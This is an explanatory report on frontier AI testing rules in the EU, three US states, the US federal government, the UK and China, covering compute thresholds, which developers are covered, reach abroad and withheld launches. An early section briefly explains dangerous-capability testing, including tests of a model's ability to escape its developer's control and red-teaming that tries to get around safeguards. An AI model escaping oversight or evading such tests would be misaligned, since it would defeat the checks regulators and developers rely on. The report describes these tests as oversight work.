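# Frontier AI testing obligations in the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom and China

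## The rules and institutions in the four jurisdictions

Frontier AI testing obligations are developers' duties, some legal and some formally voluntary, to check frontier models for dangerous abilities and report what they find. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model, the kind that runs chatbots and AI agents, at or near the highest capability of its time. Four jurisdictions matter most to a developer bringing one to market. The European Union regulates frontier models by law, through its AI Act. The United States has no federal statute on them, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own, and a presidential order of June 2026 provides for a formally voluntary federal review before release. The UK government tests models when their developers agree. In China, a company that offers generative AI to the public files a security assessment with the state internet regulator.

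### What a dangerous-capability test measures

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can cause severe harm or help a person do so. These tests usually cover biological and chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and a model's ability to escape its developer's control. Testers work backwards from the harm. For an attack on a hospital's network, they list the steps an intruder has to complete (find a flaw, write code that exploits it, spread from one machine to the rest) and turn them into tasks on an isolated mock network. They give the model the tools an intruder would have, let it try many times, and compare its success rate with a baseline, such as what a skilled person manages in a day. Biological weapons are harder to test for because testers cannot let the last step happen. They instead use written questions about laboratory work, or trials in which novices attempt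 harmless stand-in tasks with and without the model's help.

Publicly released models usually refuse requests like these, and a refusal reveals little about what a model can do, so testers want a version with few or no guardrails. METR, a US non-profit that runs such tests, notes in its summary of the frontier AI laws that the EU's guidance on access for evaluators can extend to these "helpful only" versions. In adversarial testing, or red-teaming, testers often leave the safeguards on and try to get around them. A high score on a capability test is strong evidence that a model has the capability, but a low score is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may have failed for lack of better tools, better instructions or more attempts. Regulators therefore have to consider the quality of the testing as well as the result.

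Governments ask for these tests because dangerous abilities emerge from training without the developer intending them, and the developer has to test the model to find them. The developer also controls the model, while much of the harm would fall on people outside the company. The UK's AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament in October that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to assess the risks (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). Even a government hostile to regulation can come to want such tests. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparative study from a Washington think tank, links the Trump administration's first interest in reviewing models before release to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos in April 2026. Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems on its own.

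Most of the laws single out models by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Lawmakers like this measure because a developer can estimate it before training ends and because capability tends to rise with it, but it is only a proxy for capability and does not replace testing. The threshold is 10^25 FLOP in the EU and 10^26 in the three US states, in each case with further conditions.

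A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it assesses and limits severe risks, including which abilities it tests for, what results would concern it and how it would respond to them. The state laws call this a "frontier AI framework", and the EU's Code calls it a "safety and security framework". CSIS compared nine frontier AI instruments, including six state bills, the EU's Code and a proposal by Anthropic, and found four elements in all of them: a safety framework, some publication of it, an assessment of risk and measures to reduce that risk. This agreement is due in good part to the companies, since state bills that matched existing industry practice became law and more demanding ones failed. In September 2024, California's governor vetoed the best known of the failed bills, S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely.

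### The European Union

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Articles 51 to 55 contain most of what concerns frontier developers. Articles 51 and 52 define when a model counts as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, the category that carries testing duties. Article 53 covers documentation and copyright for every provider of a general-purpose model, and Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Article 55 contains the core duty for providers of models with systemic risk, who must evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods and carry out and document adversarial testing (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

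These articles have applied since August 2, 2025, but became enforceable only on August 2, 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, has the power to enforce them. A Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts advises the office.

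The Act's wording is brief, so developers rely for detail on the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on July 10, 2025. Only one of its three chapters, on Safety and Security, deals with systemic risk. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duty in Article 55 applies whether or not a developer signs. Signing gives a developer an accepted way to show compliance, while those that do not sign must show that they comply by other adequate means. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. METR notes that Meta declined to sign, and the large Chinese developers Alibaba and Moonshot are not on the list.

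The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on July 27, 2026, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems but not its rules for general-purpose models. High-risk systems include AI in sensitive uses such as hiring, and AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. According to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems inside products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which incorporates the amendments, still gives August 2025 for the application of the general-purpose model rules and August 2026 for their enforcement. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 still have until August 2, 2027 to comply, a date set out in the law firm Kennedys' *The EU AI Act implementation timeline*.

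### The American states

California acted first with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025 and took effect on January 1, 2026. Developers must send incident reports and risk summaries to the California Office of Emergency Services. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and the legislature overhauled it in 2026 through an amending bill, S.8828. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and incident reports will go to the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security oversees. Its whistleblower protections and the requirement to file a disclosure statement with the state start on January 1, 2027. The requirements for a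 safety framework and a yearly independent audit start on January 1, 2028.

All three are binding statutes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a shared template with nearly the same definitions and thresholds, and argues that together the three laws amount to a national standard in practice because developers deploy their models nationwide. Under this template, large frontier developers write their own safety frameworks and decide much of the content. As METR explains, a company that breaks its own published commitments breaks the law. A vague framework is therefore easier to comply with than a precise one, though the statutes list topics that every framework must cover.

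An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override them with a lighter national framework. Congress has not passed such a law, so a developer still has to plan for the current state statutes.

### The US federal government

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, instructs federal agencies and places no duty on developers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to build a classified process for measuring what AI models can do in cyber operations and to design a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to the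 strongest models. The director of the NSA sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under a separate clause, this part of the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Under an older arrangement, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards institute, also tests models by agreement with individual developers. By June 2026 it had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CSIS. The order does not name CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role in designing the framework.

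It is unclear how voluntary this arrangement is. Ten days after the order, the government issued an export-control directive that cut off non-US citizens' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The directive relied on other legal powers, which the clause against licensing does not limit.

### The United Kingdom

The UK has no frontier AI law, and no dedicated bill was before Parliament in late 2026. The King's Speech of May 13, which lists the government's planned bills for the session, contained no standalone AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The country does have the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in 2023 and which now employs more than 100 technical specialists. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the institute was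 evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with leading developers and the US government.

This is voluntary, since no legal duty requires it. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18, values the institute's work but points out that it is not a regulator. A voluntary arrangement does not guarantee that testers see a model before release, or that anyone acts when the institute and the company disagree about the model's safety.

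The closest the UK has come to a statutory power is an amendment the government tabled on October 19, 2026 to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which mainly concerns protecting essential services such as hospitals and utilities. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* presents the amendment as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and consultation to follow. Smith (2026), a critic of the amendment, interprets it in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* as broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. On that reading, a developer could fall within the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. Both accounts may be right, because a broad power can be used narrowly at first. But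 the detailed rules would still have to be written, and a month after the amendment appeared, the committee still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in UK law.

### China

China's rules apply more to the public service than to the model behind it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other government bodies issued the binding Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which have been in force since August 15, 2023. The most important procedure for developers is filing, in which the provider of a public generative AI service submits a security assessment and the CAC adds the service to an official list.

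The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025, sets requirements for a safe service's training data, its model and the safety measures around the model. "GB/T" marks the standard as recommended, not mandatory. However, its stated purpose includes supporting filing, testing and evaluation, according to *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's research centre CSET. A provider that ignores the standard therefore presumably makes its own filing harder. In this respect, the standard is closer to the EU's Code than to the UK's arrangement. CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and replace their models so fast.

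The standard mainly targets services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which is a different concern from the one behind tests for bioweapons or cyberattacks. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and English versions of the same document use either.

### What applies when

The table shows the position as of December 2026. It includes the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems only because readers often confuse them with the rules for AI models.

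| Instrument | Legal force and responsible body | In December 2026 | Starting in 2027 | Starting in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 51–55 | Binding; AI Office | Applies since August 2, 2025; enforceable since August 2, 2026 | August 2: models on the market before August 2, 2025 must comply | – |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to meet Article 55; AI Office | Available since July 10, 2025 | – | – |
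| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding; mainly national authorities | Not yet applicable | December 2: stand-alone systems | August 2: systems inside regulated products |
| California SB 53 | Binding; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | In force since January 1, 2026 | – | – |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Binding; Department of Financial Services receives reports | Not yet in force | January 1: takes effect | – |
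| Illinois SB 315 | Binding; Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | Not yet in force | January 1: disclosure statement, whistleblower protections | January 1: safety framework, independent audit |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Binds agencies, voluntary for developers; Treasury, NSA and the cybersecurity agency | In effect since June 2, 2026 | – | – |
| CAISI testing | By agreement with each developer; CAISI | Under way | – | – |
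| UK AISI testing | By agreement, no statute; UK AISI | Under way | – | – |
| China, Interim Measures | Binding; CAC | In force since August 15, 2023 | – | – |
| China, GB/T 45654-2025 | Recommended standard that supports filing; CAC runs the filing | In effect since November 1, 2025 | – | – |

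## Which models and developers each regime covers

The EU and the three American states decide coverage mainly by training compute, so a developer has to estimate that first. For a large language model there is a standard approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up its training data. The six is the rough number of arithmetic operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Two are for the forward pass through the network and four are for the backward pass, when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token. For these, the sensible figure is the number of active parameters, since idle ones require no arithmetic.

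Three invented developers show how the tests work. Developer A is an American company with $20 billion in yearly revenue. Its model has 10^12 active parameters and trains on 8 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Developer B is a Chinese lab with $300 million in yearly revenue that publishes its model's weights (the trained parameters) for anyone to download. Its model has 10^11 active parameters and trains on 4 × 10^13 tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, a twentieth of A's total. Developer C is a European firm that fine-tunes B's model (trains it further) on its own data, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

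### The EU's presumption and how to contest it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) provide most of the practical detail on scope. The Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Exceptions can include or exclude a model regardless of these criteria. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech does not count, even if its training took 10^24 FLOP, because it cannot do a wide range of tasks. A's and B's models easily qualify.

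Testing duties under the EU AI Act depend on whether a model is classified as posing systemic risk. A model falls into this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A's model used 48 times that amount and B's used 2.4 times.

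"Cumulative" compute includes the main training run, the provider's later fine-tuning, and the training compute of any existing models whose weights the provider merges. It also includes the compute the provider used to generate synthetic training data, including discarded samples, unless the data are public. The provider can leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs it uses to teach a smaller one (distillation).

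The European Commission accepts any estimation method that is accurate to within 30% in the provider's best judgement. B would still be above the EU threshold if its true figure were 30% below its estimate, at 1.7 × 10^25. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach. If A trained on 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, and used half of that peak, its run would last about 112 days.

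A provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model crosses the compute threshold or the provider learns that it will. Companies allocate compute in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. The two weeks therefore usually begin before the provider has a model to test. In the notification, the provider gives the compute to two significant figures and explains the estimate.

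A developer whose estimate is below the 10^25 FLOP threshold has to keep adding later training compute to the total, because the Commission treats everything that a provider builds on one large training run as a single model, before and after release. For example, a model that starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and receives another 2 × 10^24 of training a year later crosses the threshold during that later training.

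When it notifies the Commission, a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The provider bears the burden of proof and must supply actual or forecast benchmark results. It should also add details such as the model's architecture and training data. A would have little chance of succeeding. B has a better case, because the Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, but its argument will probably fail if its model scores close to the leaders despite its modest compute. Safeguards do not help either, because the Commission's view is that a provider still has to manage a risk it has reduced.

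Even while it contests the classification, B owes the duties from the moment its model meets the condition until the Commission tells B that it has accepted the argument. B would have to notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision changed substantially.

The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models in the category, using criteria in an annex to the Act such as the model's size, benchmark results and number of users. After six months, the provider can ask for a reassessment if it gives new reasons.

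### Fine-tuning, open weights and internal use in the EU

C's position depends on a rule in the guidelines, not in the Act. The European Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one only if the change is significant, and its indicator for this is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For B's model, that threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, and C used a sixteenth of it. C is therefore not the provider of a general-purpose model and has no testing duties under Article 55. The exception is if B has expressly kept its model off the EU market, in which case C may be responsible for the whole model. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that firms making only small modifications should not carry all of the obligations.

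C should still keep a record of B's compute. If a modifier does not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a fixed limit instead. This is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (a third of 10^25) if the original model is in the systemic-risk category, and 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) if it is not. C is well under the first limit and 15 times over the second. So if B persuaded the Commission that its model poses no systemic risk, and C could not estimate B's compute, C would become a provider. It would then have documentation and copyright duties for its own changes, but still no testing duties. In practice, C can read the number of parameters off the downloaded model and, if B has published the number of training tokens, estimate B's compute by multiplication.

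The rule gives odd results for the largest models. A third of A's compute is 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, so a company could use ten times the systemic-risk threshold to modify A's model without becoming a provider. The Commission chose a relative limit because the same change takes more compute on a bigger model, and a fixed limit would treat models of different sizes unequally. But if A keeps its compute secret and the modifier cannot estimate it, the limit drops to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 48 times lower. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach the limit at present and calls the rule primarily forward-looking. A company that crosses the limit when modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the full Article 55 duties.

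A provider that publishes a model's weights under a free and open-source licence is exempt from some of the Act's obligations, unless the model is in the systemic-risk category. The provider need not keep the Act's technical documentation, prepare information for companies that build on the model or, if it is based outside the EU, appoint a representative. It still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. The licence must be free in substance, so one that allows only research use or requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users does not qualify. B gets none of these exemptions while the presumption of systemic risk stands.

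It is harder to tell whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally. The Commission counts a model as on the market if its developer uses it in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, concludes that companies cannot assume that an unreleased model is outside the Act. On the Commission's reading, the Act would cover an unreleased model if A used it to run a service for European customers or to sort job applications from Europeans.

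A court might take a narrower view. The Act defines placing a model on the market as first supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A model that A's own researchers use to design its successor could plausibly be either covered or excluded.

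### The three American states

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two tests, one for the model and one for the developer's revenue. A frontier model is one trained on broad data for general use with more than 10^26 operations, and anyone who trains or begins to train one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

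Summaries of these laws often merge the two tests. CSIS describes the state laws as covering only developers above the revenue line, and the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* describes the Illinois bill in the same way. The statutes are wider than that. In all three states, every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has to:

- publish a short transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use;
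- report critical safety incidents to the state;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

California and Illinois also forbid every frontier developer to retaliate against whistleblowers who work on these risks.

The duties most closely tied to testing start at $500 million. Only large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. New York and Illinois also require a disclosure statement from them, and Illinois requires an independent audit.

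The confusion probably arises because, in each state, the clause that sets the main civil penalties names only large frontier developers. A well-funded start-up with little revenue that trained a model using more than 10^26 FLOP would still have duties, but the state would have no obvious way to fine it for ignoring them. Its own low revenue might not keep it in the lighter tier, because its affiliates' revenue also counts. A lab with $300 million in sales counts as large if a company with another $300 million in sales controls it.

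A is a large frontier developer in all three states. B is outside all three laws regardless of its revenue, because its model was trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to qualify. If B trained a successor with five times as much compute as its current model, it would become a frontier developer with the lighter duties.

The states add the compute from the original training run to that from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and have no one-third rule for fine-tuning. The compute for B and C totals about 2.45 × 10^25 FLOP, so the state laws do not cover C on any reading.

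It is less clear whether a company that fine-tuned A's model would be covered, because its product would rest on more than 10^26 operations, most of which A had paid for. The California and New York texts define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, that much computing power, which seems to exclude the fine-tuner. The Illinois definition omits that phrase, making it easier to argue that the fine-tuner is covered.

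The Commission also counts the computation used to generate synthetic data, while the state definitions do not mention it, so it is unclear whether it counts under them. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of synthetic data generation would exceed 10^26 by the Commission's method but might not in California. A developer near the threshold therefore needs to calculate the total both ways.

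None of the state laws exempts open-weight models. Deploying a model means making it available to others for use, modification or copying, which includes publishing its weights. Giving the model to an outside tester does not count as deployment.

The state laws cover internal use more clearly than EU law does. Under them, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a frontier model, even if it never releases the model, and large frontier developers must address internal use in their safety frameworks. New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at New York's accredited universities.

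### China and the voluntary regimes

China's Interim Measures apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, and they set no compute threshold. They exclude companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Among the services covered, the security assessment and filing requirements apply only to those able to shape public opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot would be hard to exclude from this group because it can discuss almost any topic with any user.

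The Chinese rules can produce the opposite result to the American ones. A small model behind a popular chatbot needs a filing, while a far larger model used only inside a company does not. B has to file if it runs a public chatbot on its model. Publishing the weights alone does not seem to count as providing a service, but another company that builds a public chatbot on them in China is a provider with its own duties. A or C would also be providers with the same duties if they offered such a service there, regardless of the amount of fine-tuning.

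The UK does not define which models or developers are covered, because testing there is voluntary. The US federal review uses a classified threshold based on cyber capability, rather than compute or revenue, to determine which frontier models are covered.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Developer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^23 FLOP, added to B's model |
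| EU AI Act, for a model on the EU market | Systemic-risk category; must notify | Presumed in the systemic-risk category; must notify and may contest | Normally not a model provider |
| California, New York, Illinois | Large frontier developer, full duties | Not covered | Not covered |
| China | Files if it runs a qualifying public service there | Files if it runs a qualifying public service there | Files if it runs a qualifying public service there |

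### How many models pass each line

No regulator's list shows how many models these thresholds cover, and most developers do not publish their compute. The best public count comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models. It found 33 publicly disclosed models with at least 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and another 22 that it thought were below that level but could not rule out. It did not count fine-tuned versions separately.

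Two of the 33 models have estimates above the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 with fairly high confidence. Its estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is speculative, and the range it considered probable (5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26) includes values below the threshold. Another eight models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, have no numerical estimate, and some of them may also be above 10^26.

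These numbers are minimums for December 2026, because the newest models on the list date from mid-2025. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the EU's threshold in the following months. Epoch AI separately projected that the number of models above the states' threshold of 10^26 FLOP would rise from a few in 2025 to more than 200 by 2030, and warned that this could make the threshold hard to use. The number of models above 10^23 FLOP, the lower threshold at which the EU starts to consider a model general-purpose, grew in a similar way earlier. According to Epoch AI, two models had passed it in 2020, and developers released more than 40 such models in 2023 alone.

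### The dispute over compute thresholds

These counts are the basis of the first objection to compute thresholds, which is that the thresholds go out of date. Bertuzzi calls the EU's threshold outdated because it reflects the technology of 2023. By April 2026, experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update it, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. The states' threshold is ten times the EU's. If the compute of the largest models grows fourfold each year, the rate that Epoch AI used in its analysis, it would cover that gap in about 20 months.

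The EU's compute threshold fits the Act's category less well as it ages. The category is for models that rival the most advanced, and the European Commission expects that level to move, but the presumption stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until someone changes it. B's model could be well behind the frontier, and B would still have to notify the Commission, comply, and argue that the model doesn't belong in the category.

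The second objection is that a model trained with little compute can still be capable. Training methods improve, so newer models need less compute to reach the same score. Distillation lowers the count further relative to capability, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train the parent model. The developer must include the compute used to generate private training data with the parent, but that may be a small fraction of what was used to train the parent. Models that reason at length before answering also get part of their ability from compute at the time of use, which no training count includes. For this reason, Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of OpenAI's o1 from its test scores.

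Without the developer's own records, an authority cannot determine whether a model close to a compute threshold has crossed it. Outsiders often have only the model's benchmark scores from which to estimate its training compute. When Epoch AI tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold, while the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it.

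The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" but defends it as a single, easily estimated number that combines model size with the amount of training data. If the threshold were based on dangerous capabilities, a developer would have to run the tests to find out whether it was required to run them. With a compute threshold, thousands of small developers can confirm that they aren't covered by doing one multiplication.

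This argument supports using compute as a first filter, but it gives much weaker support to a fixed threshold that can't be corrected. In the EU, a provider above the threshold can contest its classification, and the Commission can designate a model below it or adjust the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. Whether these corrections work depends on how willing the Commission is to use its powers, and its hesitation over the 10^25 threshold is not encouraging.

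State regulators have less discretion. No state agency can extend coverage to a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, which falls below the threshold, and a developer above the threshold cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its model is harmless. In its findings, the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be necessary. It told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider, among other things, whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered and whether outsiders can verify it. The first review is due by January 1, 2027. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to pass another act to set a new threshold.

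## How far each regime reaches abroad, and when developers withhold a model

The EU, the three American states and China all apply their rules to companies based elsewhere. A foreign developer therefore needs to know which actions bring it under each regime, and whether it can avoid the rules by withholding its model from that jurisdiction.

### Placing a model on the EU market

The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the July 2026 amendments kept that rule. Giving a model away still counts as placing it on the market if it is part of a commercial activity. The European Commission's guidelines on scope (2025) list the usual routes to the market, including a cloud service, a chatbot on a website, a mobile app, and an API (an interface through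 which other companies' software calls the model).

Uploading weights to a public repository for download in the EU is also on the list. The provider is the developer that uploads the model, not the company that hosts the repository. A lab with no European customers or staff can therefore become an EU provider by uploading weights. The Commission decides such questions case by case, but a developer that does not restrict European downloads would struggle to argue that it had not placed the model on the EU market.

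Under Article 54 of the EU AI Act, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before placing a model on the market there. The representative verifies that the provider has written the technical documentation and fulfilled its other duties, including testing under Article 55 where that applies. It also keeps the documentation available to the authorities for ten years and answers the AI Office's reasoned requests. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and immediately tell the AI Office why. A careful representative will want to see test results before accepting, so a foreign developer should start looking for one well before launch.

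A developer's model can also reach the EU market through another company's product. If a developer supplies its model to an American software firm that builds it into a product and sells that product in Europe, the Commission treats the developer as the provider of a model on the EU market, unless the developer has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover products built on the model. With such an exclusion in place, the software firm becomes the provider instead.

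The guidelines do not directly address a European firm that downloads excluded weights in breach of the licence. By the same logic, a firm that sells a product built on those weights would be responsible for the model. It would have to summarise training data it may never have seen and, for a systemic-risk model, do the testing as well. Most such firms would presumably choose another model.

### Reaching users in the three states

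The state laws apply regardless of where the developer is based. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) concludes that they cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, which effectively means every major frontier developer in the world.

That assumption is sensible for planning, but the wording supports it better in New York than elsewhere. The scope clause in the New York State Senate text covers any frontier model that operates even partly in the state. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has no such clause, and the Illinois General Assembly text mentions activity in the state only in its section on disclosure statements. According to an analysis on the legal news site JD Supra, California is likely to apply its law to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other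 laws. A foreign developer with no business in California could reasonably argue that the law does not apply to it.

New York's clause also depends on where the model is, regardless of who put it there. If a New York bank runs downloaded weights on its own servers, the model is operating in New York even if the developer never wanted customers there. The law has no equivalent of the EU's "clear and unequivocal" exclusion, so a licence that bars New Yorkers might not protect a developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

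No US state requires a local representative. The closest equivalent is the disclosure statement that large frontier developers must file from January 1, 2027 before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois. The statement lists three contacts and the developer's main owners. The main contact must answer the state's inquiries but, unlike an EU representative, has no duty to check the developer's work or report its failings.

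### Serving the public in mainland China

Whether China's rules apply depends on where the users are. According to the legal publisher Conventus Law, an overseas company that serves only users outside China does not need to comply with the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The wording suggests that a Chinese lab offering its service only abroad does not need to comply either.

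The measures do not forbid people in China from using a foreign service, as Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* points out. They also give regulators no power to audit a foreign provider. But Article 20 allows the authorities to take technical measures against a foreign service that breaks Chinese rules, which in practice can mean blocking it. A foreign developer that wants dependable access to the Chinese public therefore has to comply.

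### What developers have withheld, and why

Developers withheld several models and features from Europe in 2024 and 2025. In June 2024, Meta postponed the European launch of its Meta AI assistant after Ireland's data protection authority asked it to delay training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The assistant launched in Europe in March 2025.

In July 2024, Meta told Axios that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. It blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Axios reported that the problem lay in complying with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation when training on European users' data, not in the AI Act. Meta still planned to release the models in the UK, which has nearly the same data protection law. This suggests that Meta worried more about how EU regulators would apply the law than about what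 it required.

Testing rules are a poor explanation for Meta's decision. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models were still a year away. In the same month, Meta released a larger text model, Llama 3.1 405B, without excluding Europe. By Meta's figures, that model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The largest vision model that Meta later withheld had less than a quarter as many parameters.

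Meta's licence for those vision models, released as part of Llama 3.2, gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, but it let European end users use products that others had built on the models. Under the Commission's later guidelines, this exclusion would probably not be enough to keep a model off the EU market, because it would have to cover such products too.

In June 2024 Apple said that it would hold back Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, in Europe because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that regulates large platforms. European Mac users could use the features in US English from October 2024, while iPhone users waited until spring 2025. The Act applied to the iPhone's operating system but not to the Mac's, which fits Apple's explanation, since a rule about the AI model itself would have affected both devices.

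OpenAI launched its video generator Sora in December 2024, but not in the EU, the UK or Switzerland. It brought Sora to the EU and the UK less than three months later. The AI Act does not apply in the UK, so it cannot explain the delay there.

In China, security and geopolitics matter more. OpenAI does not support access from mainland China, and in July 2024 it began blocking developers there who had been using its API anyway. In September 2025, Anthropic stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership, wherever they operate, citing legal, regulatory and security risks. Filing rules may have played a larger part in Apple's decision to use Alibaba's AI in iPhones sold in China, which Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed in February 2025. A local partner can make filing easier, though Apple may have had commercial reasons too.

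By 2026, the most prominent restrictions were Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, because of its hacking ability, and the US export-control directive. Neither was specific to Europe or China, as the most prominent earlier restrictions had been.

None of these companies gave copyright or a duty to test for dangerous capabilities as a reason. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a company may have several reasons and publish the most convenient one. "Unpredictable" regulation could also include the AI Act, whose details were still unsettled in 2024.

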